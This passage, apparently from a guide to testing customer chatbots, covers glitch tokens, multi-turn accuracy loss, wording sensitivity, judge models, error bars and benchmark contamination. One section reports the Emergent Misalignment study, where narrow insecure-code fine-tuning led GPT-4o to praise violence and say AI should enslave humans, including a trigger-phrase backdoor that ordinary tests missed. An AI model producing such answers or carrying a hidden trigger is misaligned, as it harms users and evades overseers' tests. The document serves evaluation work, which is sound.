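Some requests are unfamiliar because of a single token. Before training a model, engineers usually choose its vocabulary by running a separate program over a sample of text. The program starts with very short units and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur next to each other. If the sample differs from the model's training text, some tokens enter the vocabulary but almost never appear in the training text.

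The model represents each token as a list of learned numbers, its embedding. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears, apart from a routine step that may shrink it towards zero. The embedding of a token that never appears therefore keeps its small starting values or shrinks further, and the model learns nothing about what the token means. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find such tokens. For most models, they selected the 2% of tokens with the smallest input embeddings. They then gave the model prompts in which simple repetition made the token the obvious next one, and confirmed it as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%.

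OLMo's training data is public, so the method could be checked against it. The size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token had appeared in training. Testing only the lowest 2% of tokens found 175 that were under-trained, compared with 191 from testing all 49,575.

Land and Bartolo found that under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary in the models they examined. The number depended heavily on where the vocabulary came from. GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary, had 200 confirmed cases, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from the same data it was trained on, had 10. Sometimes a single document was the source, as with several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 that came from one file showing how long a Java variable name can be. When Land and Bartolo gave such tokens to OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o, many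 produced invented text or endless repetition.

Newer models have the problem too. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B by having the model repeat it, spell it and count its characters. The model failed at least one of these tests on 11.86% of the tokens. This definition of a problem token is much broader than the earlier one, since a model can miscount the letters in a word that it otherwise handles well, so the figure does not mean that the problem has grown tenfold. In one example, a model described an icon library when the request contained "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when it contained "fortawesome", which is a single token.

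Tang and colleagues also propose a fix that does not change the model. Their software replaces each known bad token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text before the request reaches the model. On ten models, this fixed 85% of the bad tokens on average and broke none of the good ones. The method requires control over the tokens that enter the model, so it suits a company that runs an open model on its own servers.

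### Conversations that arrive in pieces

A request can also be unfamiliar because of how it arrives, even if every word in it is ordinary. Benchmarks usually state a whole problem in one message, whereas customers often start with a vague question and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 problems from existing benchmarks, in programming, databases, arithmetic and other areas, into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

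The researchers tested 15 models ten times on each version, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the problem arrived in pieces. The models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces were listed in one message, so the rewording was not the cause. The split version even gave the models an advantage, because they could try again after a wrong answer.

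Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each problem, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Splitting the problem lowered the scores of good runs by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to around 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's gap to 2.8 points on whole problems, but the gap on split problems was still about 30 points. The models tended to guess at missing details, commit to an answer too early and then build on it. A company that ran the previous section's repeat tests on single messages could therefore miss how erratic its chatbot would seem to customers.

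Newer models do a little better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found an average drop of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The users in these tests were still simulated. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score on them fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, which could explain some of that fall.

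The weakness seems to come from how models are trained rather than from a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained five small models to wait or ask for details when a problem was incomplete. They then trained each one to give the same final answer to a split problem as the original model gave to the whole one. On arithmetic this closed 75% to 100% of the gap, without a stronger model's help on the answers. Split conversations were apparently not among the fine-tuning examples, although the models could easily solve the problems themselves. Until such training is common, a company can reduce the damage by restating the customer's details. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated everything so far, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the original problems.

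### Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to requests unrelated to the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On a small set of selected general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Some praised violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

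The code alone was not enough to cause this. When users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to the general questions became hostile only when that phrase was present, so a test set without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

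The 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring out the effect, so it is not an estimate of how often customers would see it. The result is still a good reason for a company that fine-tunes its chatbot on, say, refund decisions to rerun its tests on every other subject too. Although the pretraining text covers general questions well, the original model's good record on them is only weak evidence of how the fine-tuned model will answer them.

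### Surprisal as a measure of familiarity

Without access to the pretraining text, a tester can still estimate how familiar a request is by having the model predict it. For a request made up of the tokens x_1 to x_T, the average surprisal is

S(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all *T* tokens. This is the pretraining loss, measured on a single piece of text. A value of 2 means that the model typically gave each token a probability of about 14%.

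Models split text into tokens differently, so comparing them requires another unit. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, treat each model as a program for compressing files. Such a program can give short codes to text that the model finds likely and long codes to text that it finds unlikely. The ideal length of the code, in bits, is

B = −Σ_t log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

If the original text takes up *n* bytes, which is 8*n* bits, the compression rate is

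CR = 100 × B / 8n

A lower rate means the model predicted the text better. Tan and colleagues measured it for 80 base models on text collected in July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. They used newly published text to reduce the risk that the models had been trained on it. The best model overall, Gemma-4-31B, had a rate of 3.16% on C++ code, 4.15% on Python code, 7.46% on news and 9.17% on English fiction.

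News therefore took up more than twice as much space as C++, although both were equally new. A likely reason is that code follows a strict syntax and repeats the same names, whereas the next name or number in a news story is hard to guess. The difference makes a single threshold misleading. A company that flagged everything above 5% would flag ordinary news but miss C++ code that was one and a half times as surprising as usual, at 4.7%. Raising the threshold to 10% to let news and fiction through would also let through C++ at three times its usual rate.

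Length and language also distort the measure. A model predicts the later parts of a document better because it has more text to go on, so a short customer message will tend to look stranger than a long one. Qwen3-8B's compression rate on scientific papers was 1.7 percentage points lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes, the last stretch measured, than in the second kilobyte. OLMo-3-32B was close to Gemma-4-31B on English fiction (9.60% against 9.17%) but far behind on non-English encyclopedia articles (9.24% against 6.09%). Such differences between models matter because many hosted services do not report the probabilities of the text they receive. A company may therefore have to score requests with a different, open model, and the result then shows how familiar the request is to that model rather than to the deployed one.

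A sensible remedy is to give each kind of request its own baseline. The company can calculate the surprisal of its test requests separately for short English questions, pasted forms, Polish messages and so on, then look at live requests whose surprisal exceeds the 99th percentile for their kind. About 1% of normal requests will exceed it too.

Even with good baselines, surprisal misses most of the problems described above. It works best for under-trained tokens, which models give very low probabilities, but an average can hide one. In a 300-token request with an average surprisal of 2, a single token with a surprisal of 15 raises the average only to 2.04, so the tester should also look at the highest value. A request to decode a shift cipher with a shift of 2 differs from one with a shift of 3 only by a digit and a few lines of gibberish that look equally strange. The messages in a split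 conversation are short, plain sentences. Narrow fine-tuning changes the model but leaves the requests the same.

McCoy and colleagues also found that the probability of the input mattered less than that of the correct answer. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into a cipher, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. The company can't calculate the probability of the correct answer without knowing the answer. Tan and colleagues add that their measure applies only to base models, since it does not capture what models learn in later training. Surprisal is best used to pick out requests for a person to read, and a low value is no evidence that the reply will be right. (Whether an improbable reply should itself count as an anomaly is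 a separate question.)

### Measuring what the tests leave out

The most practical check compares live requests with the test set, because that is the one reference set the company can always inspect in full. The company draws a random sample of, say, 1,000 recent requests and labels each by topic, language, length and whether the reply needs a tool such as the tracking system. The results of Laban and colleagues are a good reason to record the number of messages too. A second model can do most of the labelling if a person checks some of its work. The company then labels its test items the same way and counts the number of each kind.

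It also has to decide how many test items are enough. With 30 items and no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, so 30 is a modest minimum. The uncovered share is the proportion of live requests that belong to kinds with fewer test items than the minimum. With invented figures for the delivery company, the result might look like this:

| Kind of request | Share of live requests | Test items | Covered? |
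|---|---|---|---|
| English, one message, no tool | 46% | 400 | Yes |
| English, one message, tracking system | 24% | 250 | Yes |
| English, several messages | 17% | 12 | No |
| Polish, any length | 6% | 0 | No |
| English, one message with a long pasted document | 4% | 5 | No |
| Everything else | 3% | 0 | No |

The uncovered share is 30%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000. If the chatbot answers 95% of the covered kinds correctly, weighted by their share of live requests, correctly answered requests of these kinds make up about 66.5% of all live requests. The answers to the uncovered 30% could all be right or all be wrong, so overall accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%, a range that reporting "95% accurate" would hide. Based on the table, a useful next step is to write 18 more tests with several messages, which would reduce the uncovered share to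 13%.

The company needs to combine the labels, as in the table. A test set may include plenty of Polish requests and plenty of long conversations but no long conversations in Polish, and separate counts for language and length would not reveal the gap. But combining labels quickly produces too many kinds. Twenty topics, five languages, three lengths and a yes or no for tools make 600 combinations, which at 30 items each would require 18,000 tests. The company will have to merge kinds that it expects the model to handle alike, and that expectation can be wrong. For example, most people would put shifting letters by two places and shifting them by three in the same row, but the model may handle them differently.

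## Testing sensitivity to small changes in the request

The coverage table puts requests in the same row if the company expects its chatbot to handle them alike, and the company can easily check part of that expectation. If a customer types "parcle" for "parcel", or asks when it will "get here" instead of "arrive", the right answer stays the same. A perturbation is a change like these, which alters the request but not the right answer. The company can perturb its test questions and see whether the replies change.

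### Running the test

The tester first chooses a family of perturbations. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a test suite built at Meta, sort 15 of them into four groups. For the delivery company they might look like this:

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, dropped small words, split or merged words, extra spaces | "Wher is my parcle? It was due Monday" |
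| Padding | Characters before and after the message | Five quotation marks on each side |
| Added material | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation | "This matters a lot to me. Where is my parcel?" |
| Paraphrase | Vocabulary or sentence structure | "My parcel was due on Monday. Where is it now?" |

The company's own logs are a better guide than any published list to which small changes to test, and in what proportions. Few customers put five quotation marks around a message, although the company's software might do so when it pastes the message into a longer prompt. The amount of change matters too. Brittlebench's default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which is a higher rate than in most customers' messages.

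Next, the tester checks that the right answer has stayed the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to replace words in test questions with synonyms. In one question, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, became "Ladder of necessities", which makes the question harder for people too. Across 23 models, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points after the synonym changes, but by only 1.6 points after changes to sentence structure. Accuracy fell more for larger models. Damaged questions could explain this, because damaging a question has less effect on the score of a model that could not answer the original. Some of the 7.7-point drop is therefore probably due to damaged questions rather than sensitivity to small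 changes.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with the riskiest changes. It flagged only five in which the change had removed something essential, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". But on a sample that three experts also labelled, GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. Because GPT-5 flagged so few questions, most of the mismatches were presumably cases where only the experts thought the meaning had changed. If so, the changes damaged perhaps 6% of these questions, not 0.2%. In a test of a few hundred questions, a person can read every altered version.

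The tester then runs every question under every variant, including the original wording. If some questions got only typos and others only paraphrases, the tester couldn't tell a difficult wording from a difficult question. With 200 questions, 15 variants plus the original, and five repeats of each, the test needs 16,000 replies.

The report should give the average accuracy over all the wordings, the accuracy under the worst one, and the spread between best and worst. Picking the lowest of many scores also selects for bad luck. If a test has 100 questions and every answer has an 80% chance of being right whatever the wording, the lowest score among 15 wordings will typically be about 7 points below the average. The tester should therefore run the worst wording again before concluding that it lowers accuracy.

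### Splitting the variation

Some questions are hard for a model however the tester words them, and others go right or wrong depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For *N* questions, let *m_i* be the average score of question *i* over all the wordings, and *m* the average of all the scores. Then

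total variance = m(1 − m)

item part = (1/N) Σ_i (m_i − m)²

wording part = (1/N) Σ_i m_i(1 − m_i)

and the two parts add up to the total. A question that is always right or always wrong adds nothing to the wording part. A question that is right half the time adds the most.

Here is a small example with four questions and four wordings:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average | Variance within the row |
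|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56.25% | |

The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The wording part is the average of the last column, 0.109, which leaves 0.137 for the item part. Wording therefore accounts for 44% of the variance, a share that Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score. Accuracy ranges from 50% to 75% across wordings, and a tester who used only wording A would have reported 75%. The report should also include the share of questions the model answers correctly under every wording, which here is one in four.

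The decomposition detects instability that accuracy scores don't show. Two questions with the rows 1010 and 0101 would give 50% accuracy under all four wordings, even though all of the variance comes from wording. But the share of variance due to wording means little without the accuracy, because it can also be high for a good model. Suppose a model always gets 98 questions out of 100 right and gets the other two wrong under one wording in four. It is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but wording accounts for 75% of its variance because there is hardly any other variance.

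If the tester runs each combination only once, randomness counts as wording sensitivity as well. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of getting question 4 right whatever the wording. Four single runs will still give a mixture of right and wrong answers seven times out of eight, and the formula will put this down to wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each combination once, so they treat their wording part as an upper limit. With several runs of each, a tester can split the variance three ways:

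total variance = item part + wording part + run part

The run part is the average variance between identical runs, measured by the repeat tests described earlier. The wording part covers only the differences between wordings that remain after averaging over the runs.

### How far scores fall

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows results for four of the eight models. Each figure is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful perturbation in the group, averaged over the six tests.

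| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

The paper's headline claim, that performance can fall by about 21%, refers to the smallest Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the question was in quotation marks. Changes to spelling and spacing hurt every model. Runs of extra spaces hurt Claude Opus 4.5 most, while GPT-5 suffered most from typos. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. They may have helped in some cases, since GPT-4o wrote them and probably tidied the language. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to a minimum, so it might do better in normal use. Both commercial models now have stronger successors.

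Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The caveat about single runs applies especially to GPT-5, because its users cannot set the temperature to zero.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The change was often small, since even two adjacent models swapping places counts. One such swap among six models gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, equivalent to between one and two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the ranking more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. This matters to a company choosing between two models with similar scores, but a few typos are unlikely to put the weakest model on top.

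Combined changes reduced accuracy more than single changes. Some pairs cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU by up to about 45%, and applying the same two changes in the opposite order could give a different result. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to sensitivity. In Claude Opus 4.5, it raised overall accuracy but only reduced the average loss caused by three of the word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4.

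On programming tasks, the models often failed because they copied altered words from the request into their programs. When the tester split words, for example, a model might write "numbe r" in its code, and the program would not run. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 37% to 1% under word-level changes. The program's logic could still be sound, so the drop reflects the model's tendency to copy its input more than its programming ability.

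### A flaw in the models or in the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models' reported sensitivity to wording is largely a product of how their answers are scored. Many experiments score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without examining a reply. Others search the reply for a fixed pattern, such as "B", and give no credit if the model writes out the correct option in full. Rewording the question can change how often this happens without changing how often the model is right.

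To test this, the researchers gave seven models six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each set. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compared each reply with the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90% under the older marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. ARC-Challenge was the best case. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

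Marking answers carefully seems to matter more than using a model to mark them. On a set of maths problems, the older marking software could already recognise equivalent expressions, and it gave almost the same results as the model.

Hua and colleagues make a strong case that changing the instructions has little effect on average accuracy, but their objection does much less to explain changes in individual answers. Human markers checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, the answer was right under some wordings and wrong under others, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. (A single rewording would change fewer answers, since twelve wordings give each answer many chances to change.) Repeated runs showed the same pattern, with individual answers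 changing while the average stayed steady. The average is therefore reliable for comparing models, but a customer who gets only one answer is still affected by these changes.

Brittlebench's results for the stronger models probably hold as well. The models could reason freely, and the software read the option letter from a marked place at the end of the reply. Unusual phrasing therefore did not affect the score unless the letter was missing or misplaced, and strong models seldom make that mistake. The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions but did not test typos or padding, and Brittlebench also found that paraphrases were mostly harmless.

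The headline drop of 21 points is more doubtful. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks lowered the same small Llama model's score from 33% to 11%, well below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. A model that merely misunderstood the questions should still score about as well as chance, so many of this model's replies probably had no letter where the software looked for one.

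A similar doubt applies to the large effects reported in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Tests often show a model a few solved questions before the real one, with a separator such as a comma or a new line between them. The paper compared 30 separators. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst was 18 to 29 points for three small open models, 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B, and 46 points for GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

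Su and colleagues scored the open models by comparing probabilities, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. For GPT-4o, the standard search pattern failed to match the model's replies, so they had to write a new one. GPT-4o scored at least 61% with 28 of the 30 separators but far lower with the other two, "?" and ":". The low scores could reflect a real weakness, or those two characters could have led the model to reply in a form that the pattern missed. It is impossible to tell which without seeing the replies.

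Changing the separator between the examples can change the order in which models rank. With "!", Qwen2.5-7B beat Gemma-2-9B by 5 points, and with "#" it lost by 8. Su and colleagues also claim that a tester can put any model in the lead just by changing the separator. But in the full MMLU results, Llama-3.1-8B never comes first among the three small models when all of them get the same separator, so the tester would have to give different models different separators to put it in the lead. As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose adding a line that names the separator, which is easy to do and worth copying. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 50% to 64%.

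Whether a formatting error is only an artefact depends on whether a person or a program reads the reply. In an example from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a model had to return a diagnosis in a field called "answer". When the vocabulary of the request changed, the model still gave the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". A doctor would not mind, but a program that looks for "answer" would find nothing. If the delivery company's chatbot passes refund amounts to a payment system, rigid matching is the correct way to score its replies.

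Replacing rigid matching with a judge model also introduces the judge's own sensitivity to wording. In a small test reported in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under two equivalent instructions on only 8 questions out of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger test with 25 judges and 880 items. It measures how often each judge's verdicts agree when the instruction is reworded and when it is repeated unchanged. The difference between the two rates is the effect of rewording. When Llama-3.3-70B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99% of the time under identical instructions and 77% of the time under different wordings, so rewording lowered agreement by 22 percentage points.

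The average loss was 18 points for coherence ratings, 6 points for deciding whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 points for choosing between two texts. Some recent judges did better on coherence (Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6 points), but Claude Opus 4.7 still lost 18. Subtracting the noise in this way does not work for a judge that is already very noisy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5 points on coherence, but it agreed with itself just 67% of the time, so it had little stability to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

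Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it compared each reply with a known answer, and human markers largely agreed with it. Rating how helpful or polite a chatbot is will be closer to the coherence case, so a company that uses a judge for this should reword the judge's instructions as well as the customers' requests.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested models on medical triage, where a changed answer can mean a missed illness or a wasted hospital visit. They altered descriptions of patients by swapping or removing the patient's gender (leaving out cases where gender matters medically) or by making the tone more emotional or hesitant. One patient had written that their arms sometimes hurt when they sneezed; in the emotional version, the arms "really sometimes hurt". Five models then answered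 three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral.

The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original description. On the originals, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 89.9%, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors.

An altered tone might be a clue about the patient's condition, so the researchers also analysed separately the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after the change. In these cases, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, but by 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It fell by only 1.3 points for MedGemma, a medical model that had the lowest score on the original cases. A hospital that compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B on the original cases alone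 would have seen a gap of less than 2 points, and might well have chosen the cheaper one.

This result is less open than most to the objections about marking and randomness, because the answers were yes or no and each model's answer was the majority of three runs. However, none of the five models is recent. The comparison with doctors is weaker. Doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the same cases, but the researchers had kept only cases on which the doctors' majority answer did not change, so the doctors were almost bound to look consistent. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation does not prove that the two descriptions are medically equivalent.

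### Why a harmless change can matter

"Parcel" and "parcle" are nearly the same word to a reader, but a misspelling can split one familiar token into two or three that rarely occur together, so every later calculation starts from different numbers. Training on varied text teaches the model to treat many such inputs alike, but nothing guarantees that it will do so for all of them.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside small open models with up to 4 billion parameters. A model turns each request into a long list of numbers, its internal state, which it updates layer by layer. If *h* is that state, Δ*h* is the difference between the states for two requests with the same meaning, and *p* is the probability of the right next token, then for small differences

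|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇_h log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

approximately. The first factor on the right measures how strongly the log-probability responds to changes in the state, and the second how far apart the two states are. In Llama-3.2-3B the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier they trained, by contrast, drew pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models fail to group requests by meaning, which leaves room for the answers to differ.

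However, a high upper limit does not show that the difference itself is large. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to a common length before measuring, which limits the distance between any two of them to 2. Their better evidence is that the sensitivity fell when they forced the two internal states to match at a chosen layer. This is not very surprising either, since later layers that receive the same state tend to produce the same answer. The work gives a plausible account of where the sensitivity arises in small models, but testers cannot yet use it to predict which wording will cause trouble.

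### What the results cover

If the company finds that its chatbot gives the right delivery day on 97% of questions under the worst of 15 perturbations, that result applies only to those 15 changes, at the strength tested, on those questions. If it generates paraphrases at random, it can also put a bound on the failure rate for paraphrases it didn't test. For example, if the chatbot correctly answers all 12 random paraphrases of one question, the true failure rate for paraphrases of that question could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to paraphrases like the ones the generator produces. If GPT-4o wrote them, they may all be more fluent than anything a hurried customer would type.

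The tester should include some small changes that ought to change the answer, such as adding the word "not" or moving the date by a day, and check that it does change. A chatbot that gave the same reply to every request would pass a test that only checked whether answers stayed the same.

A request can be changed in endless ways. Brittlebench's 15 perturbations can form 210 ordered pairs and 2,730 ordered triples, and real customers combine typos, emotion and odd punctuation in a single message. Rewording a request can also change the probability of a rare harmful reply by orders of magnitude, and a test that scores a few hundred ordinary answers would almost certainly miss that change.

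Whatever caused GPT-4o's low scores with two of the 30 separators, a tester who picked three separators at random would have had an 81% chance of missing both and reporting that the choice made only a modest difference. Trying all 30 revealed them, but only because somebody had thought to test separators at all.

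## Re-evaluating on new data and over time

Altering existing test questions reveals only the weaknesses that those alterations bring out. Questions that customers have asked since the last test can reveal others. They can also give the company an accuracy score with a known margin of error, but only if they are fresh, meaning they could not have been in the model's training data, and come from the same source as the requests on which the company wants to predict accuracy. A score on July's questions is weak evidence about December, when customers may be asking about gifts and holiday delays.

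### The margin of error

Suppose the company draws 1,000 requests at random from last month's logs, its staff work out the right answers, and the chatbot gets 900 of them right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items like these as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible requests. The margin of error is therefore the same as for repeated requests, 1.96 times the standard error, except that *s* is now the share of correct answers and *n* the number of independent items:

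SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The standard error here is 0.95 percentage points and the margin is 1.9 points, so the chatbot's accuracy on the whole pool is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. One of its examples is a published test of tool use with 20 questions. If a model got all 20 right, the formula would give a margin of error of zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

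Related items widen the interval. Suppose that staff had instead taken 100 customer problems and worded each of them ten ways. The chatbot will tend to get all the wordings of an easy problem right and many wordings of a hard one wrong, so the tenth wording adds little information. Miller corrects for this with

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s)(s_jc − s))

where *s_ic* is the score of item *i* in group *c*, and the sums cover every pair of different items in the same group. When items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In the extreme case, where all ten wordings always share the same result, the 1,000 items are worth only 100 and the margin widens from 1.9 to 5.9 points.

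With Anthropic's models, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test, by 3.05 on another, and by 1.88 on a set of school maths problems that appear in several languages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes this correction.

Asking each question several times reduces the error from random variation in replies, but not the error from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, four replies per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score. At temperature zero, a true-or-false question that the model would get right 60% of the time scores 100%, and one it would get right 40% of the time scores 0%. In a similar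 example, this triples the variance from the choice of questions.

### Old tests and new ones

None of these formulas corrects for contamination, which occurs when test items or close copies appear in the training data. A model can score well on such items by reproducing memorized answers. Developers train on so much web text that they have trouble keeping published tests out.

Researchers can look for the effect by writing a new test that resembles an old one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Image classifiers were noticeably less accurate on the new photos, but their ranking stayed much the same. Many researchers have attributed the drop to small differences between the two sets of photos. If so, even a careful attempt to repeat the original procedure produced a slightly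 different mix of photos.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems that matched the difficulty of the public GSM8K. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K for some model families, according to a summary in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). The 2026 paper also cites an experiment in which researchers removed one answer option from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to guess it. GPT-4 reproduced the exact missing option 57% of the time.

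More recent projects renew their tests regularly. *MathArena* (2025) runs models on maths contests as they take place, so a model released before a contest cannot have trained on its problems. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME, whose answers were already online, than expected from their 2025 results. The contest has 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the gap for any single model could be chance. The pattern across many models is better evidence, although any remaining difference in difficulty between the two contests would affect all of them.

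Contamination is also one reason SWE-Bench-Verified stopped being useful. The 500 software bugs in this set, which was used in the agent experiments described earlier, come from public code repositories that also contain the programmers' fixes. In the tests reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini recited the changed line of code and its line number when given only the task's ID.

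These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they do not show how much this raised their scores. Engineers also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), usually automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that had never seen the fixes would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84% on the full set, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

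OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so by that estimate the best model must have passed some broken tasks. This was possible because some checks accepted incomplete fixes. New tasks are less likely to be contaminated, but someone still has to check that correct answers pass and wrong ones fail.

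*SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new coding tasks automatically and continuously. Its team runs every model five times with the same instructions and tools, and reports the standard error. Developers have begun to rely on such projects. For example, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview and DeepSeek-v4-Pro among the models whose release materials used MathArena.

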